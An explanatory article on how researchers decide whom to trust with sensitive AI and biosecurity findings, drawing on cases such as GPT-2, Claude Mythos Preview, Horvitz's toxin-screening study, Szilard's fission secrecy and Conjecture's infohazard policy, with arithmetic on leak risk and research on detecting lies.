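# How trust networks for sharing sensitive AI research are formed and vetted

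## What is a trust network for sensitive AI research?

A trust network is a set of people who share sensitive research with one another because each believes the others will handle it well. In artificial intelligence, most of them work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and some work in government. An author who fears that a result would speed up a technology they think is already moving too fast, or help somebody build a weapon, may send it to a few people instead of posting it online.

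This departs from custom. In 2019, The Verge's *AI researchers debate the ethics of sharing potentially harmful programs* still described AI as open by default, with researchers widely sharing code, data and models.

### What researchers hold back

Companies guard their know-how about training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally does not publish work that broadly improves AI systems, such as work on more efficient language models or better learning algorithms, because it does not want to speed up AI progress.

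Sensitive AI research can be as little as a single number, such as a language model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Models learn to make these predictions from an enormous collection of documents during pretraining, a long phase that comes before they learn to chat or solve problems. A rival who knows the perplexity has a fair idea of how good a company's underlying model is. AI companies typically guard such figures closely as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, however, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the logarithm of perplexity on a body of company code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for the latest models. He conceded that this gives competitors a clearer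 picture of where OpenAI stands, but decided that shared safety measures across the industry mattered more. The post doesn't explain how to achieve those scores.

Findings about what a model can do are different. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write convincing fake news stories, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company then released progressively larger versions, and the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. Many researchers had thought from the start that the concern was exaggerated.

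A more recent case, concerning cyberattacks, is harder to dismiss. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so they could fix their own systems first. Anthropic reported severe flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* cautions that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and profits if people think the model is formidable. Mint still found the warning credible, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the effort.

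The best-documented example comes from biology. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI tools to design altered versions of the toxin ricin on a computer. They sent the sequences to four companies that make DNA to order and screen orders for dangerous material, and nearly all the sequences passed. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), when Horvitz's group brought the result to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them that they probably did not want to distribute the paper. The group kept the project confidential while the screening companies fixed their software. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

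Horvitz's group borrowed its method from computer security, where people who find a flaw customarily keep it quiet until a fix is ready. The same custom could cover weaknesses in AI models, such as a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safety training. But weaknesses are not always kept secret for safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had held back research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, along with work that showed Google's own models performing poorly, for Google's strategic advantage. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is keeping a secret for safety or for profit.

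### Information hazards and exfohazards

This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm done by falsehoods. The definition doesn't require the information to do more harm than good.

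Bostrom classified information hazards partly by what is shared. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a competent physicist, and sometimes proof that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public, which saves an attacker the search. All three matter to a trust network. A member who shares no files or methods, but mentions that a cheaper way of training exists, may already have given away most of the secret.

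Some writers on AI safety found Bostrom's term too broad, because it covers both the plot of a novel, which harms only a reader who hears it too early, and the recipe for a plague. In online discussion, the term had become better known in a narrower, odder sense, as knowledge that hurts whoever learns it. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, proposed keeping "infohazard" for that sense and using "exfohazard" for information that is destructive collectively. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also credits him with the new word. Yudkowsky's realistic example is the DNA sequence of smallpox, which doesn't hurt the person who reads it but which he would prefer nobody knew. His fanciful example is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials, which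 the average person might even gain from knowing, because they could sell the secret.

Exfohazards call for trust in a way that spoilers do not, because the harm falls on people other than the listener. Somebody halfway through a novel wants to avoid the ending, but somebody offered a training secret usually wants to hear it and may benefit from it. The listener's self-interest therefore gives the sharer no protection.

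The new word has not replaced the old one. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and might as well keep doing so. A more serious worry is that both words make hiding a fact sound public-spirited by calling it a hazard. Bostrom himself warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

### Publishing, telling nobody, telling a few

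Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, compiled summaries of the main essays on the subject, and one of them puts the decision into a formula for risks that could end humanity. The value of a public statement is

V = ΔI − ΔIH

where ΔI is the rise in the chance of survival because people are better prepared, and ΔIH is the rise in the chance of catastrophe because people with bad intentions, too, have learnt something. Nobody can measure either term with any precision. The formula is useful mainly because it shows what telling a few people is supposed to achieve, which is to keep most of the first term and get rid of most of the second. This can work where the people able to mend a problem are few and easy to find.

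Open publication lets other researchers repeat the work, find mistakes in it and devise countermeasures. Critics of OpenAI said in 2019 that it mattered more when the research might be dangerous. Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia, told The Verge that withholding models like GPT-2 puts academics at a big disadvantage because the models take money to build. The large drawback of open publication is that it can't be undone, whereas an author who holds a paper back can still release it later.

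A researcher who tells nobody about a discovery can still share it later and doesn't have to trust anyone else to keep it secret. This makes most sense when the discovery is powerful and others are unlikely to make it soon. If other laboratories will make it within months, secrecy delays its spread only that long. Withholding GPT-2 became much less useful because comparable models had appeared by the time OpenAI released the full version.

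The harm from secrecy builds up slowly and is easy to miss. People who could have fixed a flaw never hear of it, mistakes survive because no outsider sees the work, and arguments inside the project may go to whoever has the most influence. One essay in Nonlinear's collection concludes that secrecy helps an organisation in the short run but damages it later. Corey Wood, who compiled the notes, doubted that this is always true, since private companies routinely hide their product development and do not seem to suffer for it. Secrecy can also slow other people's work, which is an advantage to a company that wants to slow AI down. When DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, the head of the start-up Iris.ai warned that they would stifle innovation (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025).

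Sharing sensitive research with only a few people is a compromise between publishing it and keeping it secret, and the biology case shows how well this can work. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that ten months of confidential work with partners across several sectors produced fixes that screening companies around the world have adopted. Neither publication nor silence would have achieved this as safely. Horvitz is describing his own project, but the fixes clearly came before the paper.

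The first drawback of this compromise is leakage. If each member of a network leaks a given secret with probability p, and members fail independently, then the chance that at least one of n members leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with five members, 33 percent with twenty and 87 percent with a hundred. Real people's failures are not independent, so the exact numbers mean little, but a network that seems safe with five members can be close to useless with a hundred, even if no member is careless.

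In the discussion of *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, one participant doubted that any affordable vetting or security would keep out the intelligence services of the great powers. Secrecy would then keep the research from everyone except the most capable and dangerous readers. This is a hunch with no data behind it, but it is a sensible reason not to rely on a circle of acquaintances to stop a spy agency, even though one can slow casual spread.

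People outside the network cannot check the work or add to it, and a private circle that knows things others do not can sour relations in a small field. Outsiders may also ask who gave the insiders the right to choose. In April 2026, OpenAI restricted its biology model GPT-Rosalind to customers it had approved. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, responded that society does not let companies decide how much poison may go into a child's drinking water, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian article that relays reporting by *TIME*. But refusing everybody also hurts legitimate scientists. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, called blanket refusals by chatbots both frustrating and the right decision.

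### Discretion, shared aims and judgement

An author who decides to share sensitive research with only a few people needs to trust each of them in three ways. Recipients need the discretion not to pass the research on, aims close enough to the author's that they won't use it against the purpose for which it was shared, and the judgement to recognise what is sensitive.

A person trusted with sensitive AI research needs discretion, shared aims and good judgement about what is sensitive. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train language models at a tenth of the usual cost, worries about the consequences, and asks three colleagues for advice. The first is discreet but doesn't share the researcher's aims. He works for a large AI company, and although he tells no one about the method, six weeks later he is using it to build a stronger model. The second lacks only discretion. She wants AI to slow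 down as much as the researcher does and understands how much the method matters, but she tells her partner everything, and her partner tells his colleagues. The third lacks only judgement. He is discreet and shares the researcher's worries, but he publishes a paper on a different subject with a chart of his training costs, and any specialist can tell from the chart that a cheaper method exists. Good judgement isn't enough by itself either, since a competent spy would also have it.

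Sharing secrets can go wrong even among friends, because sensible people disagree about what is dangerous. A listener who thinks the supposed hazard is trivial or wrong may feel free to discuss it, so one sceptic can be enough to spread a secret. One remedy is for listeners to go by the sharer's opinion of the danger and keep quiet even when unconvinced. This rule needs an exception for things the listener already knew or later works out alone. Otherwise, anyone could silence a colleague by confiding a fact that the colleague had known for years. But a hint can steer a person's research for months, and they will still feel that they worked out the eventual discovery alone.

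Some organisations write such expectations down, as the London AI company Conjecture did in 2022, while others rely on good manners.

### Knowledge and access

What a person receives matters as much as who they are, because only some of what is shared can be withdrawn later. An author can stop telling a former confidant new things and ask them to keep quiet about the rest, but can't take back what they already know. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record every request, refuse some of them and close an account the same day. It loses that control over any copy of the model it hands over. OpenAI, for example, could cut off any customer who used GPT-3 over the internet, but it could not recall the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded.

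The choice is becoming more pressing as companies accumulate unreleased models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying an Axios report, describes systems at OpenAI and Anthropic far more capable than anything the public can use. One idea under consideration is to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Researchers there warned that even internal use carries risks.

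Data falls between access and knowledge. When Horvitz's group submitted its paper to *Science*, the editors first rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The solution was to publish the paper and restrict access to the sensitive material. Scientists who want that material apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, giving their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of non-disclosure before they receive anything. The scheme also allows material to be declassified if the danger passes. Microsoft describes this as responsible access in place of secrecy. IBBIS can refuse an applicant, but once the applicant has the files, it has little beyond the signed agreement to control how they are used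 or shared.

People keep what they have learned even after a company cuts off their access. If Anthropic ended a partner's use of Mythos, for example, the partner's engineers would still know about the flaws the model had found for them.

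## How does a network form, and who decides on a new member?

### The physicists' secret, 1939–40

A trust network can begin with one worried person writing to people they know. Physicists' attempt to keep atomic research from Nazi Germany started this way. Its organiser was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had neither a job nor a home in 1939. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the attempt from the participants' papers and later interviews.

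Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also found scientific secrecy alien, and his patents on his ideas made them suspect that he wanted money.

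In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If the splitting released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

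Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he believed was doing the same experiments. He explained the danger but added that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

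Fermi and Szilard had meanwhile found the same thing. Fermi disliked withholding the results, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. When the French paper appeared, he argued that no secret remained. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. They put the dispute to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist.

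While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends recruited through their own friendships. Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans Halban, a close friend who worked with Joliot, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Britain. They proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had discovered what first. The journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

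Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he feared that rivals would publish first and that his team would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were promoting. Szilard was right about the physics, but Weart thinks the French might have found his plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

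After one refusal, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Over the next year Szilard could only withhold his own work and plead with others. He held back a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication before they had established themselves. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore work in a reactor. But Pegram reconsidered and asked Fermi to keep it secret.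 German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

A committee restricted the publication of fission research after Szilard's appeals had failed. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group discussed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government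 involvement.

Breit had no more legal power than Szilard, but he had a title, the editors' cooperation and an answer to the worry about credit. The timing also helped, because the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Szilard had needed every laboratory that could make the discovery to agree, while Breit needed only the editors who handled the papers. AI has no such checkpoint, because researchers can put papers online without an editor's approval.

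### Conjecture's written procedure

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) put in writing most of what Szilard had tried to arrange by letter and cable. It applied to discoveries that would speed up AI capabilities. It covered code, new training techniques, and even the fact that the company was interested in a technique others had already published. The policy was meant to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to other policies.

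Conjecture's chief executive was Connor Leahy, now at ControlAI. He knew from experience how easily others can get around secrecy. As a student in 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a similar model. He later helped found EleutherAI, an open research community where hazardous findings were difficult to contain. When Conjecture started, it said it would keep work private by default so that people would share deliberately, and that it did not want to make sharing as hard as possible.

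The policy had three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the information less restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, inside or outside the company | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as all of Conjecture or another laboratory | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
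| Public | Anyone | Already unrestricted, and impossible to take back |

At Conjecture, every secret or private project had an access list that recorded who knew about it and which facts they could mention more freely. People who left a project stayed on record as knowing the secret. Conjecture accepted that the list was a small security risk, but without one nobody could be sure whom they were allowed to talk to about the project.

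At Conjecture, a member of a secret project who wanted to bring in someone new first had to discuss it with the project leader and then inform the other members, who could object. If anyone objected, an "infohazard coordinator" made the decision and could still admit the newcomer. If nobody objected, the coordinator could refuse anyway, but was supposed to do so only if he had private information against the person. The member could tell the newcomer nothing about the project until his name was on the list. Conjecture considered this delay an advantage, and the rule applied even to someone the member met at a conference who had a brilliant idea related to the project and whom she might never see again.

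A member's objection at Conjecture was not a veto, and the coordinator, Leahy, always made the final decision. He could act on a confidential complaint without exposing the person who had made it, but the members had no way to check his reasons. He also knew every secret in the company, because Conjecture wanted one person to have a full picture of its research. This meant that a careless or dishonest coordinator could give away all of it. If Leahy was unavailable, the role passed to three named colleagues in turn. In joint projects, the partner organisation's coordinator had access too.

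The procedure specified who decided but gave no standard for judging whether a candidate was trustworthy. Members had to ask whether the person needed to know. The accompanying advice was to take extra care with engineers who work on AI capabilities, executives, public figures and people with a record of sharing hazardous information. Conjecture preferred not to employ people who struggled to keep secrets, but doubted that candidates could predict whether they would. One reader of the policy complained that, apart from a short list of examples, it left the project leaders and the coordinator to decide what counts as hazardous.

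Trusted outsiders had a say in what was published but not in who was admitted. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and three other well-known safety researchers, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, for this role, but none had yet confirmed. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a second version on Conjecture's website, kept the rule but dropped these names. It also replaced the names of Leahy's successors with job titles. Consulting outsiders has a drawback, because they have to learn the secret to judge it, and they still know it if they advise against publication.

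The policy is now mainly of historical interest. It was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, but Leahy had announced in March that the company was winding down. The line of succession covered an executive's absence but not the company's closure.

More recent arrangements often cover models and data, and different bodies make the decision. IBBIS, which controls the data from Horvitz's toxin study, has a committee of experts and tells applicants what information they must provide. The US government was less explicit in June 2026, when it reportedly told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" at first. Hashim welcomed the intervention but was frustrated that officials had not defined what would make a model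 safe to release.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Conjecture justified its restrictions with the leak formula turned round. If q = 1 − p is the chance that one person keeps a secret, all n people keep it with probability qⁿ. To find the largest group that keeps a secret with a probability of at least 90 percent, one solves qⁿ ≥ 0.9 for n, which gives

n ≤ ln 0.9 / ln q

and rounds down. For q = 0.99 the right-hand side is 10.5, so the group can have ten members. For q = 0.95 it is 2.05, so the group can have two.

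| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 30 keep it | Largest group with a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 105 |
| 99% | 74% | 10 |
| 95% | 21% | 2 |
| 90% | 4% | 1 |

The group includes the person who made the discovery, so a limit of two leaves room for one confidant. Conjecture calculated the odds that 30 people would keep a secret if each were 99, 95 or 90 percent reliable, and concluded that a secret shared with the whole company would leak. That follows at 90 or 95 percent, but at 99 percent the secret would be kept about three times in four. The result depends almost entirely on q, each person's reliability, which Conjecture had not measured. For 30 people to have a 90 percent chance of keeping a secret, each would have to be about 99.65 percent reliable, and an interviewer can't distinguish that from 99 percent.

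Adding even a few people makes a leak more likely. If ten people who are each 99 percent reliable consult four equally reliable outsiders, the chance of keeping the secret falls from 90 to 87 percent. If each of the ten instead tells an equally reliable partner, it falls to 82 percent. Conjecture warned its staff about romantic partners for a similar reason. An employee may be right to trust his own partner, but if everyone told their partners, he would have to trust everyone else's partner too.

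People who share an employer, an office or a circle of friends are unlikely to leak independently of one another. Conjecture listed several causes that could affect a whole team, such as long-running or frightening projects and having to keep a secret from trusted friends. According to Zvi's *AI #162*, Anthropic had two leaks within a week in spring 2026. One revealed the existence of the unreleased model Mythos, and the other revealed the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A common cause is at least as easy to imagine as a coincidence.

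Shared causes make a leak-free outcome more likely than the formula suggests, provided that average reliability stays the same, so Conjecture's calculation was too pessimistic on this point. Suppose a team of 30 is equally likely to be in a good period, when everyone is 99 percent reliable, or a bad one, when everyone is 91 percent reliable. Average reliability is still 95 percent, but the chance that nobody leaks rises from 21 percent to 40 percent, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad periods.

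The calculation was too optimistic in assuming that all ten members are equally reliable. People usually confide first in those they trust most, so the tenth member is likely to be less reliable than the second. If the first five members are each 99 percent reliable and the next five 95 percent, the chance that all ten keep the secret is 74 percent, compared with 90 percent if all ten were 99 percent reliable.

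One leak can also cause others. The French paper of March 1939 revealed only that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard was right that the number of neutrons was still worth hiding. But once the French published, Fermi saw no reason to stay silent, and the other papers followed. The formula treats the first leak as the end of the secret, so it doesn't account for how much a network can still protect or give away afterward.

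### Passing on what someone else considers dangerous

A company's policy can bind its employees, but researchers also discuss ideas with people at other organisations. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have tried to define precisely the norm that a listener should defer to the sharer's view of how dangerous an idea is.

In their version, a person who hears X from somebody who considers it hazardous must tell nobody until they would have learned X anyway. This makes the exception for independent knowledge a matter of degree, so somebody who would have worked X out a week later has to keep quiet for only a week.

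The argument for the norm is that researchers disagree about how AI might go wrong, and the correct view, whichever it is, probably looks unconvincing to most of them. Suppose ten people learn something dangerous and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If they judge independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will feel free to publish it. Under the norm, whether they may publish doesn't depend on their own judgment of the danger, so an author can confide in them without making a leak much more likely.

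A critic objected that this norm would let anyone who thought research hazardous stop others from discussing it. If Alice described her own research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it hazardous, the listener might have to keep quiet. Some people think nearly everything is hazardous, the critic argued, so the rule would stop discussion. Defenders replied that only Alice's opinion counts, because the listener learned of the work from her. The critic accepted that version but thought it added little to ordinary good manners, since people already know not to repeat what a friend wants kept private.

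Manners may not be enough to keep sensitive research confidential. People keep quiet about a friend's illness because it is the friend's own business, which they can respect without being persuaded of anything. But someone who promises to keep a training method secret because it is said to endanger the world may feel released from the promise if they think that claim is false. That reason alone makes the confidentiality rule worth stating openly.

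The norm still has gaps. Nobody can know when they would have discovered something alone, and the person estimating this may be eager to publish. The norm also lets listeners use the secret in their own work, as long as they don't pass it on. And it doesn't protect against independent discovery. Joliot had found the neutrons in his own laboratory, so the escape clause would have left him free to publish.

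### Zero, one or everyone

*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post its writer expected to be unpopular, rejects keeping secrets among a few people. Citing the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, it argues that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. The writer also believes that nothing can be very dangerous once everybody understands how it works, so sharing a secret among a few people gives them a head start without making anybody safer. The post concludes that anyone who knows of a hazard and strongly suspects that somebody else knows it too should tell everybody, after some process of disclosure to the local government.

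The writer conceded that "permanently stable" and "stable for a long time" are different, and the argument fails because of that difference. Suppose each member of a group has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret through any one year, and that failures are independent. A group of ten then has an even chance of keeping it for about seven years, a group of 30 for a little over two years and a group of 100 for about eight months. None of these groups would keep a secret forever, but a secret may need to last only until somebody has fixed the problem. Horvitz's group needed ten months, and 30 people with the same reliability would have about a 78 percent chance of keeping a secret that long.

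The claim that universal knowledge makes things safe is weaker still. It fits software flaws, which people can repair once they know about them, but smallpox would be just as deadly if everyone knew its genetic sequence. One reader who sympathised with the post suggested separating hazards that people can mitigate from those they can't. Since a lone discoverer is unlikely to know which kind they have found, the reader favoured responsible disclosure, a practice that Horvitz's group borrowed from computer security. Responsible disclosure also requires a few people to keep a secret for a while.

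The sceptic's case is stronger when no fix is coming and other people are working on the same problem. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that after the war, the former bomb scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted there was "no secret to be kept". In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. Weart lists discoveries that led to the bomb, several of them made independently by more than one team. Keeping one of these discoveries secret could only delay rivals, and the same is probably true of a training method that several AI companies are looking for.

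The post also notes that people who believe every shared secret should be made public have good reason to hide that opinion if they want influence in a community that values secrecy. Asking candidates for membership what they think of secrecy would therefore identify only those who answer honestly.

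## What does personal acquaintance show about a person?

Someone who has known a candidate for years has seen how he treats other people's secrets, so she doesn't need to ask what he thinks of secrecy. Her opinion is also quick and easy to get. In 1939 Weisskopf could cable his friend Halban immediately, whereas the secret might have come out before a formal inquiry into Halban was finished.

### What friends and colleagues notice

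Colleagues see behaviour that isn't on an application, such as whether someone forwards drafts without asking or removes a chart from a talk because it reveals too much. Watching people makes them easier to predict. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, participants tried over many rounds to predict another person's choices in a moral task, and by the last ten rounds they were right 78 percent of the time. They predicted an antisocial peer more accurately (83 percent) than a prosocial one (73 percent), which is encouraging for anyone trying to spot bad behaviour.

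Discretion is harder to observe, because people who leak a secret seldom tell its owner. Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, asked 152 people about 20 kinds of secret, such as theft, infidelity and unhappiness at work. The participants had been told 1,843 such secrets in confidence and admitted passing on 475, or 26 percent. These were personal secrets, so the rate for AI research may be much lower. At the same rate, an author who confided in five people would face a 78 percent chance of at least one leak.

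A friend's clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a researcher has told ten secrets to a friend who leaks at this average rate, and she learns of one leak in five. The chance that she has never heard of a leak is (1 − 0.26 × 0.2)¹⁰, or about 59 percent. A clean record is therefore less than twice as likely with a friend who never leaks as with an average one. She learns more from whether he tells her other people's secrets, because if he does, he will probably repeat hers too.

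Even a discreet friend may reveal a secret he thinks is immoral. In one of Salerno and Slepian's experiments, participants imagined a friend confessing something and begging them to tell nobody. About 34 percent would have told somebody if they considered the secret immoral, compared with 14 percent if they didn't. With real secrets, people who felt outraged and wanted the person punished were more likely to talk, but participants did not reveal immoral secrets more often overall. A researcher who has never repeated gossip might still expose a company's training method because he thinks the company is doing harm, and even friends of many years may never have seen him face that choice.

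Friends also overestimate how far they share each other's aims. Goel, Mason and Watts, in *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks*, asked Facebook users about their political attitudes and those of their friends. Friends tended to agree. But when they disagreed on an issue, they were unaware of it about 60 percent of the time, according to Goel (2010), in *What Your Friends Don't Know About You*, and even close friends who discussed politics usually didn't know. People seem to guess their friends' views partly from stereotypes of them and partly from their own opinions.

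People hide some of the disagreement on purpose. *It could turn ugly* (Cowan and Baldassarri, 2018) found that Americans keep their political views secret specifically from people who disagree with them. Political opinions are not the same as opinions about AI, but the incentive to hide them is similar. A researcher whose friends all want AI to slow down has a reason to keep quiet if he would rather speed it up, and his friends will probably assume that he agrees with them.

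People show their judgement mainly in their work, so a co-author may know it better than a friend from university does. Even long acquaintance doesn't guarantee an accurate picture. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends, relatives and others who had known them for 14 years on average. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation was only 0.34 for open-mindedness and 0.29 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Either group could be mistaken, since people flatter themselves and friends are partial. But an author who relies on a friend's opinion of a candidate should know that the candidate might describe himself quite differently.

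Some things never come up between friends. The average person has about 13 secrets, five of which they have told nobody, according to *The psychology of secrets* (Young, 2024). Friends also seldom see each other face a large temptation. Someone who has returned every borrowed book for 20 years may never have had the chance to sell a secret worth millions. People who had known Sam Bankman-Fried for years were shocked when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

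### Can people tell when someone is lying?

An author could ask a candidate whether he has ever leaked anything and watch his face for signs of lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 speakers. The messages lasted about 52 seconds each, and usually half were lies. The judges had no lie detectors or special training.

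People judging whether others were lying were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear, a tendency researchers call truth bias. Even the most successful group in any of the experiments averaged only 73 percent. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked for individuals who were unusually good at spotting lies. The best scored about 75 percent, no higher than the luckiest guesser would be expected to score, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

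The judges' accuracy would be less useful in vetting, where liars are probably rare, than it appears when half the statements are lies. Suppose 1,000 people apply to join a trust network and 20 of them lie about their past. An interviewer as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges would catch about nine of the liars and wrongly suspect about 382 honest people. Rejecting everyone the interviewer suspected would lower the share of liars only from 2 percent to about 1.7 percent, and would turn away more than a third of the honest applicants.

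Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, so their average doesn't settle whether friends do better. Familiarity may still help, since judges who had some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 55.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for judges who had none. But judges were also more likely to believe familiar speakers, which is a weakness when the speaker is an opportunist.

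For *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (2016), Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues recruited 45 pairs of students who had become friends within the past month. One student in each pair watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips on camera, showing real feelings during half of them and faking the opposite during the rest. The other student then watched the recordings, along with recordings of a stranger, and guessed which reactions were genuine. Accuracy was 61 percent for friends and 48 percent for strangers.

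Five months later the researchers repeated the experiment. Close friends' accuracy in judging each other had risen from 56 to 66 percent, although the rise could be chance (p = 0.09), and less close pairs had not improved. When the judges rewatched the old recordings, they still scored 56 percent, which suggests that their friends had become easier to read, rather than that the judges had become better at reading them. This is bad news for vetting, because an opportunist has no reason to become easier to read and may learn which signs of sincerity his friends look for.

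The students were faking reactions to films, so their friends had no reason to avoid the truth. When the truth would hurt, closeness can make people worse at detecting lies. Morris and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people judged whether their romantic partner was honest about finding somebody else attractive. They were less accurate than strangers, especially when their partner was hiding an attraction. A researcher who has brought a friend into a network has a similar reason not to notice dishonesty, because it would be embarrassing to have misjudged the friend.

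Friends do have the advantage of still being around when a lie comes to light, which a short experiment can't measure. In a diary study that Morris and colleagues also cite, people's lies were more likely to be discovered eventually if the relationship was close. How long the two people had known each other, or how often they met, made no difference. A friend is better placed to notice a candidate's story changing over two years than to detect a lie from signs such as blushing.

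### Vouching along a chain

Authors don't know everyone worth telling about their work, so they rely on vouching. An author trusts Alice, Alice vouches for Ben, and Ben vouches for Carla. If the author, Alice, and Ben each judge the next person correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. With six links, it is about 53 percent.

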